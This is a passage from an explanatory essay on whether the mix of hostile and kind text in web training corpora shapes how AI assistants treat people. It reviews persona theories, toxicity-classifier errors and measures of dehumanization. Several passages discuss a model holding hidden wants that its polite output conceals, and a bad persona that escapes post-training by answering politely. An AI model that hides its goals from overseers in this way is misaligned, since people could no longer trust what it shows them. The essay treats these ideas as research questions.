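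The first kind matters most to an argument from human kindness, but audits so far have not measured it. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), from the company Essential AI, is one of the most thoroughly labelled web corpora, with 23.6 billion documents and labels in twelve categories. Its broad document types include reference and educational pages, forums, advertisements, and personal pages such as blogs. The other categories cover subject matter, the kind of thinking involved, difficulty, correctness and damage to the text. No label covers whether the writer wishes anyone well. *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) lists quality, toxicity, duplication and topic as examples of what recent work on training text has examined. Of these, only toxicity has much to do with attitudes toward people, and a low toxicity score shows at most that a page isn't abusive.

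Web crawls may also underrepresent caring text. People do much of their comforting and congratulating in private messages and closed groups, and *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) notes that Common Crawl leaves out pages that require a login. The most frequent sites in Common Crawl include Blogspot, Wikipedia, eBay and the European Union's site.

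## The case that overall proportions say little about the model

Other writers reject the assumption, shared by both cases so far, that a model ends up with roughly the average attitude of its training text. A base model can write as a troll or as a nurse, depending on whose writing the preceding text resembles. On this view, how a chatbot treats people depends on which character the prompt or post-training selects, and the ratio of hostile to kind writing on the web matters little.

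Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also think the ratio matters little, but for a more pessimistic reason. They believe that learning to predict people does not give a system human desires, good or bad.

### One model, many characters

In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus described base models as simulators, which can play many characters without being any of them. In an example from Scott Alexander's blog post *janus simulators*, a chatbot tells a user it likes them because the model predicts that its friendly character would say so. If the model were playing Darth Vader, it would promise to destroy the user instead.

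Another pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist (2025), applied the idea to chatbots in *the void* and argued that developers had left the assistant character badly underspecified. In the comments, nostalgebraist added that most of the character's notable traits came either from people's early, perhaps thoughtless, choices or from the model filling in what nobody had specified.

Marks and colleagues, who credit both writers, call their version the persona selection model. In pretraining, a model learns many characters, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems. Post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the chatbot behaves. Each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. When developers reward a patient answer to a rude question, the model gives more weight to characters who would have answered patiently and less to those who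 would have snapped.

Context alone can make a base model much more helpful. One early method put fourteen example conversations before the user's question, which made a helpful reply the most likely continuation without changing the model's parameters. Similarly, Marks and colleagues argue that base models can write good code but often write poor code because good code is not always the most probable continuation, and that post-training draws out the better version. If kindness works the same way, the average kindness of the web does not limit how kind an assistant can be.

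The essay also cites research on models' internal activity, which found an "Assistant Axis", a direction that separates assistant-like characters from others. The axis already exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Models can still draw on hostile characters too. One pattern of activity in OpenAI's GPT-4o responds to quotations from morally dubious characters, and amplifying it makes the model misbehave more.

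A finished chatbot does more than simulate, however. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user flips a coin to choose the Assistant's next task. Heads meant an easy probability problem, and tails meant planning how to poison a city's water supply. The model continued the user's text with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, even though the user was the one reporting the result. Across many variants of the test, the base model usually gave the two sides about equal chances. The Assistant's preferences had apparently influenced what the model wrote for the user.

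Marks and colleagues want developers to add stories about admirable AI systems to training text, because the Assistant is an AI and the language model will draw on the AI characters it knows. Their theory, the persona selection model, implies that text about characters who resemble the Assistant matters a great deal, much more than the hostile share of the whole corpus.

### How far an opening shifts the odds

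Suppose 4% of the documents in a corpus are hostile, an illustrative figure close to the shares some hate-speech detectors report. Given no prompt, a base model that has learned the corpus well should write a hostile document about 4% of the time.

Now give the model a polite question and the first words of an answer, and suppose that such openings are 50 times rarer in hostile documents than in others. The new chance follows from Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not:

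odds after the opening = odds before × (frequency of the opening in hostile documents ÷ its frequency in other documents)

The odds of hostility before the opening are 4 to 96, or 1/24. Multiplying by 1/50 gives odds of 1/1,200, or a chance of about 0.08%. If the opening is instead a slur-filled rant that is 50 times more common in hostile documents, the odds are 50/24, or about 2.08, and the chance is 2.08 ÷ 3.08, or about 68%. The corpus is the same in both cases, but hostility is about 800 times more likely after the rant than after the first opening.

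The table repeats the calculation for a corpus with twice as much hostility, and for one where 0.3% of pages promote hatred or violence, as in FineWeb.

| Opening | 0.3% hostile | 4% hostile | 8% hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally common in both kinds of document | 0.3% | 4% | 8% |
| 50 times rarer in hostile documents | 0.006% | 0.08% | 0.17% |
| 50 times commoner in hostile documents | 13% | 68% | 81% |

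Doubling the hostile share roughly doubles the odds in every row, while changing the opening from polite to abusive multiplies them by 2,500. This difference is the main mathematical basis for the argument that context matters more than proportions.

The calculation assumes that the model reproduces the frequencies in its training text, that each document is either hostile throughout or not hostile at all, and that the added hostile documents begin in the same ways as the existing ones. The calculation applies only to a base model, before any post-training.

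Real models follow the same kind of formula fairly well. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 example answers from characters such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. They modelled its behaviour with the logarithmic version of the rule, in which the log odds after the examples equal the log odds before plus the log of the frequency ratio. On held-out data, the formula's predictions correlated with the model's behaviour at 0.98. However, the evidence grew less than proportionally with the number of examples, so ten polite sentences provide less than ten times as much evidence as one.

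The factor of 50 is made up, and harmless wording can be much weaker evidence than that factor implies. Gehman and colleagues gave GPT-2 harmless openings, many of them from sentences that later turned toxic, and at least 1.9% of its continuations were toxic.

### Predicting people without wanting what they want

Yudkowsky and Soares answer readers' questions on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, they imagine an excellent actress who learns to predict every drunk in a particular bar. Learning this does not make her drunk, and her predictions would get worse if it did. She could later play one of the drunks convincingly while staying sober.

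People often predict what an angry friend will do by feeling a little of the anger themselves, which works because human brains are alike. A language model starts out with nothing like a human brain, so Yudkowsky and Soares see no reason for it to predict anger by becoming angry, or kindness by becoming kind. They say a model trained only on the kind things people have said might move readers to tears with beautiful sentiments, but "it wouldn't be real". If they are right, a corpus with no hostility would not produce a model that cares about people, nor would a corpus full of hatred produce one that hates them.

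Yudkowsky argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting a person is harder than being that person. Someone making up a nonsense word can choose any word, but a predictor has to work out which one that person will choose. He concluded that a system trained on a different and harder task than living a human life would be unlikely to think as humans do. A commenter objected that this establishes only what the training task is, and that a model could still predict people by imitating or simulating them.

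If Anyone Builds It accepts that human text makes human concepts more salient to an AI, but its section *If AIs are trained on human data* adds that "this doesn't help much". It doubts that an AI would pick up preferences from whatever concepts its text mentions. If an AI did, *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?* notes, it would care about Hell about as much as Heaven unless something biased it toward what people speak of fondly, and the optimistic view needs such a bias.

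The actress is an imperfect comparison because she had wants of her own before she took the job, whereas a network must acquire any wants through training. It could readily take them from the characters it has learned. Marks and colleagues expect training to reuse the machinery for simulating characters rather than build goals from scratch. They concede that much heavier post-training could change this, but they had not noticed their theory becoming less accurate during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

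The argument also matters less for fears about abusive chatbots, because abuse upsets the user whether or not there is any real hostility behind it. It matters more for Yudkowsky and Soares, who are mainly worried about a future system powerful enough to act on wants that never showed in its polite output.

### Where the mix could still count

Proportions could set a model's default when the context gives no guidance. In the table's first row, the output share matches the corpus share. *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (Başar, Matusevych and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for the words "may" and "must". In mostly written American English, "may" expresses possibility 83% of the time and permission 17%. The researchers tested whether a model's internal representation of each "may" was closer to its average for one sense or the other. On sentences without any preceding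 context, GPT-2 got 99% of the possibility cases right but only 26% of the permission cases. When a carefully written sentence came first, it got at least 95% of both right. The default was less consistent in a small set of remarks to toddlers, but the main result fits the idea that larger models use context when they have it and otherwise lean toward the more frequent sense.

A chatbot's context is rarely empty, since post-training and the developer's instructions both steer the model toward the Assistant. But emotional conversations can move a model away from the Assistant region of its internal activity, according to work that Marks and colleagues cite. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) proposes that a model's default persona also influences its behaviour when a prompt asks for a different one. If so, the default would matter well beyond uninformative prompts, and whether its influence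 is good or bad would depend on what that persona is like.

Frequency may also affect how well a model learns a trait. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) trained a small model to compare pairs of things, such as countries, by a numerical attribute. With too few worked examples, the model learned shortcuts based on how common a name was or where it appeared in the sentence, and never learned to compare. A model might likewise need enough examples of kindness to learn more than polite phrases.

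At web scale, though, most broad traits probably pass that threshold easily. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) searched 17 snapshots of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for internal directions corresponding to persona traits, and found that these directions emerged early in pretraining and stayed stable. Even the 0.3% of FineWeb that is hateful amounts to a great deal of text, so halving or doubling it seems unlikely to affect whether a model learns the concept of hatred.

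The most serious objection is that the characters most like a helpful assistant may themselves be hostile. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a view that post-training assembles the assistant from fragments of many speakers' personas, and that the assistant inherits whatever values those fragments contain. If the people who answer technical questions online are often contemptuous of beginners, the assistant could pick up some of that contempt along with their expertise.

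Proportions matter, but the relevant one is the share of hostility among people who act like assistants. A million more racist pamphlets could double a corpus's hostile share without changing any answer on a help forum. Adding some sneering answers to the forum would hardly affect the total, but it could change the characters who most resemble an assistant. An audit that reports one percentage for the whole corpus cannot distinguish hostility in pamphlets from hostility in forum answers.

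Post-training might overwhelm even these nearby influences. In a comment on nostalgebraist's essay, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic described a toy model with one good persona and one bad one. He guessed that text about AI risk might shift their relative weight by "a couple bits", where each bit doubles the odds. He thought post-training applies many orders of magnitude more pressure. Doubling a 4% hostile share shifts the odds by about one bit, so by his reasoning it would hardly matter.

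Vivek Hebbar replied that training may not resemble Bayesian updating closely enough for this argument to work. Jan Kulveit worried that models form their abstractions in pretraining, and that heavy pressure afterwards could entrench something unwanted, such as a character practised in doublethink. Hubinger's comparison depends on how much of the pressure separates good characters from bad ones. However long post-training lasts, a bad character loses no weight if it gives the same polite answers as a good one.

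### What each view predicts

The three views imply different results if a developer were to double the hostile share of a corpus while keeping its size and the post-training the same. The table lists these results.

| View | Base model | Finished assistant |
|---|---|---|
| There is enough hostility to worry about | Noticeably more hostile text, even after harmless openings | More hostility in at least some situations, because post-training does not remove everything the model learned |
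| Most text is neutral, helpful or kind | Slightly more hostile text | Almost no change, because kind and neutral text still far outweighs the rest |
| Overall proportions matter little | About twice as much hostile text after uninformative openings, but a much larger effect from changing the opening | No change, unless the added text involves characters like the Assistant |

If doubling the share made the finished assistant clearly more hostile, that would support the worried view. If nothing happened, that would count against the worried view but wouldn't help us choose between the other two, since both predict little change from such a small amount of text.

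A larger change to the corpus would distinguish the optimistic view from the persona selection model. If half the corpus were hostile, the assistant would be much less friendly under the optimistic view, because the model would no longer be learning mainly from decent people. Under the persona selection model, the assistant would be fairly normal, provided that enough helpful characters remained to learn from and post-training still selected one of them. Replacing helpful text with neutral text would also test the two views, since it would reduce goodwill without adding hostility.

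Yudkowsky and Soares could accept any of these results for today's chatbots. Their claim is about what a system wants, which they expect to differ from what humans want whatever the mix of training text. Counting rude or friendly replies therefore cannot confirm or refute it.

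## Whether toxicity scores measure hostility toward people

Many of the percentages in this debate come from toxicity classifiers, which researchers have found make large errors in both directions. Flagging friendly swearing or news of a massacre makes the web look more hostile than it is, while missing polite contempt makes it look less hostile.

### How a comment gets its score

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes an early toxicity classifier built by Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. Human raters labelled 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors argue about articles, as toxic or non-toxic. Jigsaw then trained a neural network to predict those labels from the text. Such a network gives each new comment a score between 0 and 1. Users pick a threshold, and the toxicity rate is the share of texts that score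 above it.

Jigsaw uses the same definition for its public Perspective service, where a toxic comment is a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. The definition concerns manners and their effect on a conversation, not whether the writer wishes anyone harm.

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service and found that its definition of toxicity did not quite match its training labels. The definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but the instructions let raters mark a comment toxic for either reason. Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of each text, perhaps 85 words, an undocumented limit. It would therefore miss an insult in a comment below a long article. If the limit already applied in 2020, the toxicity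 rates for WebText and OpenWebText may mostly reflect how documents begin.

Jigsaw also normalised the scores on a set of texts that was half toxic, so even a score that was accurate for that set would overstate the chance that ordinary text is toxic. In that set, an accurate score of 0.9 would mean odds of 9 to 1 that a text is toxic. If only one text in 100 is toxic, the starting odds are 1 to 99, and the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 99, or a chance of about 8%.

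According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will run until December 31, 2026. After that, nobody will be able to score new text with it.

### Friendly swearing and dialect

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) compared Perspective's toxicity scores for pairs of harmless phrases with the same meaning. "I saw him yesterday" scored 6%, while an African American English version containing the word "ass" scored 95%. "What's up, bro!" scored 7%, and an equally friendly greeting in African American English scored 90%.

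The team also trained classifiers on two collections of tweets that raters had labelled. One classifier wrongly flagged as offensive 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. Tweets counted as inoffensive only if the raters had labelled them that way, so the comparison leaves out any friendly tweets that the raters mislabelled as offensive.

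Raters probably misjudged quite a few texts. When new raters saw tweets in African American English with no information about the author, they said 42.5% could offend someone. The figure fell to 33.1% when the instructions pointed out the dialect, although some raters may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes earlier research in which raters with more racist views tended to mark African American English as toxic but not anti-Black language.

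*A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, Nery and colleagues, 2024) still found this problem in most of the methods it tested on YouTube, Twitter and interview data. Heavy use of African American English expressions could lead the methods to rate speakers as much more toxic than others discussing nearly the same subject.

Dialect errors probably change a web corpus's overall toxicity rate very little, because Dodge and colleagues classed only 0.07% of C4's documents as African American English. Friendly swearing in other kinds of English is presumably more common, but the audits did not count it separately.

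### Naming a group

Jigsaw's early classifier also gave a high toxicity score to the sentence "I am a gay man." "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments in its training data but in only 0.5% of all comments. If 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the team's test set, then more than half of the comments containing the word were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 ÷ 0.005 ≈ 0.58). The classifier had learned a real pattern in how rude commenters used the word and wrongly applied it to people describing themselves.

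As a remedy, Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 harmless examples from Wikipedia articles that used the affected words. This reduced the differences in false alarms between identity terms by 29% and left the classifier's overall accuracy almost unchanged. Adding the same number of random examples didn't help.

Commercial services still had the problem years later. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five services, including Perspective, and found that they often relied on group names such as "black" to predict hate speech. The services also wrongly flagged replies that argued against hatred. The reliance on group names may help explain why more OpenWebText documents had high scores for identity attacks than for toxicity, since some of the documents may merely discuss a group.

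### The pages that C4's word list removed

Filtering by word list is cruder and produces the same mistakes. C4's list began as a way to keep "bad" words out of a search engine's suggestions. Dodge and colleagues compared the versions of C4 with and without the list and estimated each document's dialect from its vocabulary. The list removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in white-aligned English.

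The team sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into clusters by vocabulary, and only 31% fell into largely sexual clusters. Other clusters covered science, medicine, law and politics. Among the identity terms the team checked, words for sexual orientations had the strongest link with removal. The team also read a sample of removed pages and found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were inoffensive or non-sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating.

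A filter like this could make a corpus more hostile toward a group while lowering its toxicity rate. Suppose it removes a lesbian couple's wedding blog because of one listed word but keeps a courteous essay arguing that such couples make unfit parents. The remaining text about lesbians is then less friendly, even though it contains fewer listed words. Dodge and colleagues did not test whether this happened in C4, but they recommend against filtering web text with word lists.

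### Polite hatred

In *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3 to write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, to test classifiers on hatred expressed without rude words. About half the statements were hateful, and 98.2% of the full set contained no slurs or swear words. One hateful example claimed that breeding had made a group's members good at sport and entertainment but little else.

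The team tested HateBERT and another hate-speech classifier on statements that human raters had checked. Each classifier had an AUC of 0.57, meaning that a randomly chosen toxic statement scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Meta used HateBERT to estimate that about 0.2% of the documents in Llama 2's English text were toxic, so that estimate could miss a good deal of politely worded hatred.

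The test was especially hard for HateBERT because the team had steered some of the statements to fool it. But HateBERT did only slightly better, at 60%, on a collection of mostly implicit hate that people had posted on Twitter. Training on ToxiGen raised the two classifiers' results to 96% and 93% on ToxiGen's own test, but only to 67% and 66% on the Twitter collection. So classifiers can learn to recognise polite hatred written by a model without becoming nearly as good at recognising it in human writing.

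*Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) found a similar weakness in AutoMod, the moderation tool of the streaming site Twitch. In the audit, AutoMod caught 22% of hateful messages overall but only 6% of those from ToxiGen and 7% of those from the Twitter collection.

### Reports of hatred

A newspaper that reports a politician's racist speech usually has to repeat some of it. Mendu and colleagues attribute their labelling model's weak results on hate and violence to such pages. That model, GPT-4 Omni, produced the estimate that 0.2–0.3% of web pages promote hatred or violence.

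The team tested it and Perspective on 491 pages that two experts had labelled. In the table, precision is the share of flagged pages that the experts agreed were toxic, recall is the share of toxic pages that the classifier found, and F1 combines the two.

| Classifier | Pages it had to find | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Omni | Promoting hate or violence | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
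| GPT-4 Omni | Toxic sexual content | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4 Omni | Toxic in any of five ways | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Perspective | Toxic in any of five ways | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.63 |

Sexual pages are easier to classify, probably because pornography has its own vocabulary. The figures for hate and violence also come from a small test, in which only 43 pages promoted either. If the rates apply to all 43, the model found about 26 of them, missed about 17 and wrongly flagged about 10 other pages.

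The precision figures may not hold for a real crawl. About a third of the test pages were toxic, compared with 4.1% of Common Crawl. A real crawl therefore has many more ordinary pages for each toxic one, and a classifier could wrongly flag some of them, although most, such as recipes, are easier to judge than the test pages.

Perspective missed about half of the toxic pages, even though the team split each page into 500-character pieces and used the highest score. But some of the five harms, such as health disinformation, don't require rude language.

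The choice of model can matter even more than the written definition. Given the same instructions, Gemma 2, an open-weight Google model, found 23% of the toxic pages, and a version of DeepSeek's R1 found 3%. The team had tuned the instructions for GPT-4 Omni, so the comparison doesn't show that the other models are bad at the task in general. But two audits using the same written definition of toxicity could report very different rates.

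### Re-checking the worst documents in Dolma 3

A re-check of Dolma 3, the training corpus for Olmo 3, shows how much these errors can distort a percentage. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* looked for harmful documents in a large sample of the corpus, using a small classifier from the safety project of Maini and colleagues that scores documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (severe). Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model, then re-scored 975 documents that the classifier had scored 5 and 1,000 that it had scored 3 or 4.

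| Classifier's score | Share of documents | Result of the re-check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (safe) | 77.4% | Not checked |
| 1 | 9.7% | Not checked |
| 2 | 8.2% | Not checked |
| 3 | 2.7% | 85% received a lower score |
| 4 | 1.0% | 98% received a lower score |
| 5 (severe) | 1.0% | 2.7% confirmed as severe, 61% benign (0 or 1) |

The classifier rated 1.0% of documents as severely harmful, but the stronger model confirmed only 2.7% of those, or 0.027% of the corpus (about 1 document in 3,700). The stronger model also raised 3 of the 1,000 documents with a score of 3 or 4 to severe. Those two scores cover 3.7% of the corpus, so this adds about 0.01%, for a total of roughly 0.04%.

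The researchers treated the larger group of documents with scores of 3 or more as harmful. The re-check would also shrink this group, from 4.7% of the documents to at most about 1.8%, even if every document with a score of 4 stayed in it.

Typical false alarms were records of who owns a web address, lists of keywords for pirated films or software, search-engine spam, source code and chemical safety sheets. A safety sheet is full of words like "fatal" and "toxic" because it is meant to keep people from getting hurt.

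The 0.04% is also incomplete, because nobody re-checked the 95.3% of documents that scored 0 to 2. If 1 in 1,000 of those were severe, they would add about 0.095%, more than twice what the re-check found among the flagged documents. The re-check therefore shows that the classifier flagged mostly the wrong documents, but it doesn't establish the right percentage. Claude Opus 4.6 also makes mistakes, and severe harm on this scale includes much besides hostility.

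The false alarms did little damage to the project. The researchers added short moral reflections to flagged documents, and they chose a low threshold because a needless reflection on a safety sheet does little harm, while a harmful document that the classifier missed might get no reflection. The classifier was good enough for this purpose, but using it to count harmful documents would be very misleading.

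### Comparing corpora with a flawed classifier

People who use toxicity scores can reply that if a classifier makes the same mistakes everywhere, it can still rank corpora and track changes over time, even if none of its percentages is right. Elazar and colleagues ran one classifier over many corpora, so their results are more useful for comparison than figures from different audits.

However, comparing corpora by their toxicity scores works only if the classifier's errors are about equally common in each, and often they aren't. Suppose a classifier flags 60% of hateful pages and 10% of pages that report or discuss hatred, and 0.3% of the pages in each of two corpora are hateful. In one corpus, 1.2% of pages report or discuss hatred, as in Common Crawl, so the classifier flags 0.18% + 0.12% = 0.30% of all pages. In the other, 3.5% do, as in FineWeb, so it flags 0.18% + 0.35% = 0.53%. The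 second corpus looks almost twice as hateful only because more of its pages report or discuss hatred.

Comparisons between languages can be even more misleading. In their review of Perspective, Hartmann and colleagues cite an abusive Hindi word that scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

The classifier also has to stay the same. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without publishing a record of the changes. When other researchers re-scored the prompts in *RealToxicityPrompts* with a later version, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 went the other way, so the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. Re-scoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a widely used toxicity test. A drop in the toxicity rate between two audits may therefore mean only that Jigsaw updated its model. Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9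 million texts, but researchers can't use the archive to score a new corpus.

Toxicity scores are most trustworthy when both the classifier and the kind of text stay fixed. A developer can run a saved version of an open classifier on a corpus before and after filtering to see whether rude text has become rarer. The filter has to work differently from that classifier, though, because a classifier used for both filtering and measuring would miss the same text both times.

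Scores are also useful when the concern is rudeness, as for a company that doesn't want its chatbot swearing at customers. And they can help researchers choose which of several billion pages to read closely, as long as the researchers also read some pages with low scores. But to estimate how many pages express hostility toward people, researchers need more than a toxicity rate. They also need to know how many flagged pages are harmless and how many hostile pages the classifier missed, and the audits rarely measured both.

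## Hatred of groups and contempt for humanity as a whole

Even a perfect hate-speech detector would not measure the attitudes toward people in general expressed in a corpus. Hate speech attacks particular groups, usually on behalf of another group. For example, a nationalist might write in a pamphlet, "Our grandmothers cleared this valley by hand, and we won't let those vermin take it from our children." The writer hates the newcomers but also expresses gratitude to the old and a wish to protect the young. A corpus could therefore contain a lot of ethnic hatred but very little hatred of people in general.

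### Hatred on behalf of someone

*Unifying Models of Intergroup Hostility in Online Discourse* (Gerard, Mendelsohn and Lerman, 2026) examined 2.86 million posts from TikTok, Twitter/X and Truth Social during the 2024 US presidential election. A language model labeled each post for six elements of hostile rhetoric. The most common was dividing people into "us" and "them", which appeared in 2.1–3.0% of posts, depending on the platform. Presenting a group as a threat appeared in 1.0–1.5%, and dehumanizing language in 0.3–0.6%.

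The study defines a threat as a target that endangers the security, values or future of the writer's own group, so a writer who describes a threat presumably wants that group to be safe. One example post complains that the country can't afford healthcare for "our own citizens" while billions go to Israel. Posts that distinguished between groups had about twenty times the odds of presenting the target as a threat compared with posts that didn't, after allowing for the other four elements.

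This fits the idea that group hatred usually comes with loyalty to another group, but the study's design made any other result unlikely. Gerard and colleagues took their six elements from theories of conflict between groups, and an election sorts people into sides. A post expressing equal contempt for everyone would not have fitted the scheme.

### Two ways to deny that someone is fully human

The psychologist Nick Haslam, in *Dehumanization* (2006), argued that people use the word "human" in two senses. Uniquely human characteristics, such as self-control, civility and moral sensibility, separate people from animals. Human nature consists of characteristics central to being a person, such as emotion and warmth, whether or not animals share them. According to *Human, or Less than Human?* in the magazine In-Mind, people see politeness as unique to humans but not part of their nature, curiosity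 as part of their nature but not unique, and imagination as both.

Each sense has its own form of dehumanization:

| | Animalistic | Mechanistic |
|---|---|---|
| Qualities denied | Self-control, civility, moral sensibility, higher thought | Emotion, warmth, curiosity, a will of one's own |
| The person seems like | An animal | An object or a machine |
| Typical feeling | Disgust or contempt | Indifference |
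| Typical setting | Conflict between ethnic groups | Medicine and technology |

1000-Word Philosophy's *Dehumanization* (2025) illustrates animalistic dehumanization with the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, during which Hutus called Tutsis "snakes" and "cockroaches". For mechanistic dehumanization, Haslam points to complaints that modern medicine treats patients as passive and interchangeable. A doctor who says "Move the hip fracture to bed nine" may feel no ill will toward the patient.

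The animalistic form of dehumanization depends on a high opinion of humanity. "Cockroach" works as an insult because the speaker thinks a human being is worth much more than an insect and denies that certain people count as human. A milder version is common even without conflict. Haslam describes research in which people attributed more of the emotions thought to be uniquely human to their own group than to other groups.

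The mechanistic form of dehumanization is closer to the indifference that many people fear from advanced AI, and it doesn't require a hated group. In three studies, Haslam and his collaborators found that undergraduates attributed the traits of human nature more to themselves than to the average student. Wanting to look good did not explain the difference. The studies show people seeing others in general as slightly less human than themselves, which is much milder than contempt.

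People can also be loyal to their own group without hating others. Haslam cites a study of Israelis' attitudes toward an ultra-Orthodox group, in which favouring one's own group was unrelated to endorsing aggression, but dehumanizing perceptions helped explain why people who saw more conflict endorsed more aggression. A model could presumably learn loyalty from human writing without learning the hatred that sometimes goes with it.

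### Measuring dehumanizing language

Mendelsohn, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky (2020), in *A framework for the computational linguistic analysis of dehumanization*, made the first known attempt to measure dehumanization by computer on a large scale. They studied how the *New York Times* wrote about LGBTQ people from 1986 to 2015, using 93,977 paragraphs that mentioned them. They also used the whole newspaper to train word vectors, which place words close together if they occur in similar contexts. The method has four components:

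- Negative evaluation: how pleasant the words in the paragraph are, what attitude the verbs imply, and how pleasant the 500 words closest to the group's name are.
- Denial of agency: whether members of the group do active things, such as searching, or passive things, such as waiting, and how powerful the words closest to the group's name are.
- Moral disgust: how close the group's name is to words such as "sin" and "pervert".
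- Vermin metaphors: how close the name is to words such as "rats" and "termites".

By most of these measures, the newspaper's language became more humanizing. The word "gay" moved away from the disgust words and the vermin words. "Homosexual" did not, and by 2015 its closest neighbours included "bestiality" and "pedophilia". By then the newspaper used the word mostly in quotations and in sexual or clinical contexts, which may explain part of the difference. The verb measure of agency also fell over the 30 years, though it fell for the word "American" too.

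These measures capture which words appear near a group's name, which can differ from the writer's attitude. In 1999 the words around "gay" were unusually negative because the newspaper was reporting on the murder of Matthew Shepard, a gay student. Only three paragraphs explicitly mentioned vermin, and all three criticised comparing people to vermin. The method is good for tracking one group's treatment over time, but it can't measure how much of a corpus is dehumanizing.

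More recent work labels individual texts. Engelmann, Trolle and Hardmeier (2024), in *A Dataset for the Detection of Dehumanizing Language*, drew on film subtitles and on political forums in Common Crawl. Their best classifier, a version of HateBERT, found 55% of the dehumanizing passages in a labelled set, and 65% of the passages it flagged were dehumanizing. It also flagged 8.03% of 565,304 unlabelled paragraphs, but the team had selected these by keyword, including the names of groups and of vermin, so the figure is not a rate for the web.

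Larger models do better, but they often confuse dehumanization with other kinds of hatred. In *Beyond Hate Speech*, Saffari, Shafiei and colleagues (2024) tested four of them on sets in which half the posts were dehumanizing, so guessing would be 50% accurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 84.6% when the other half mixed hateful and harmless posts, and 78.4% when the other half was all hateful in some other way. The other three models scored 69% or less on the second, harder test. Errors also varied with the target. Mistral, for instance, wrongly flagged many posts about gay men and missed more of the dehumanizing posts about refugees. The best models now are much stronger than these four, so they are probably more accurate.

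Better models can't remove all of the uncertainty, because people disagree about what counts. Mendelsohn and Budak (2025), in *When People are Floods*, looked for seven dehumanizing metaphors in tweets about immigration, including immigrants as water, vermin and an invading army. They asked about eight people to judge each of 1,600 tweets. Agreement among the judges was only 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When a tweet counted as metaphorical if at least 30% of its judges saw a metaphor, the best methods ranked a metaphorical tweet above a non-metaphorical one about 75% of the time. When the threshold was 80%, they did so about 87% of the time. Some of these metaphors are so familiar that people who favour immigration use them, as in "waves of immigration".

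The election figures are also uncertain because dehumanizing posts are rare. The labelling model that Gerard and colleagues used found 91% of the dehumanizing posts in its test, and 71% of the posts it flagged were in fact dehumanizing. But a third of the test posts were dehumanizing, while the model gave that label to only about 0.5% of posts in the full collection. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 400 ordinary posts, about half of that 0.5% would be false alarms.

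### Contempt for people in general

All of these methods look for a target group. Mendelsohn and colleagues start from a list of group names, and Saffari and colleagues ask the model to identify the groups in a text. The sentence "Humans are a plague on the Earth" uses the same kind of imagery as ethnic hatred, but it targets all humans, including the writer and the reader. A detector might flag it because of the word "plague" or miss it because it names no particular group.

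Psychologists use questionnaires to measure attitudes toward people in general. Lawrence Wrightsman's Philosophies of Human Nature scale, from the 1960s, covers beliefs about whether people are trustworthy, altruistic and independent, among other things. Scott Barry Kaufman and colleagues published a personality scale in 2019 that includes "faith in humanity", with items such as whether people are mostly good. Many national surveys include a simpler question about whether most people can be trusted or you can't be too careful. Majorities in the Nordic countries say most people can be trusted, but only small minorities do in much of Latin America.

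These answers can't be converted into a share of web text. Survey respondents are all asked the same question, while people who write about humanity online choose to, often because something has upset them. Distrust is also different from ill will, since someone who always locks her bicycle may still wish other people well.

Four invented sentences show how much a count of "misanthropy" could run together:

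- "People are selfish, which is why we need fair courts." This is a low opinion of people, but the writer wants them to live well together.
- "Third double shift this week. I hate people." A tired waiter is complaining about customers.
- "The planet was better off before we arrived." This judges humanity unfavourably but doesn't call for harm.
- "The sooner our species dies out, the better." This wishes for the end of humanity.

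Only the last of the four clearly expresses the attitude people would least want an AI to have. None of the audits discussed so far has a category for any of them. The estimate that 0.2–0.3% of web pages promote hatred or violence is no substitute, because contempt for humanity could be rarer or more common than that.

### Would hatred of groups spread to everyone?

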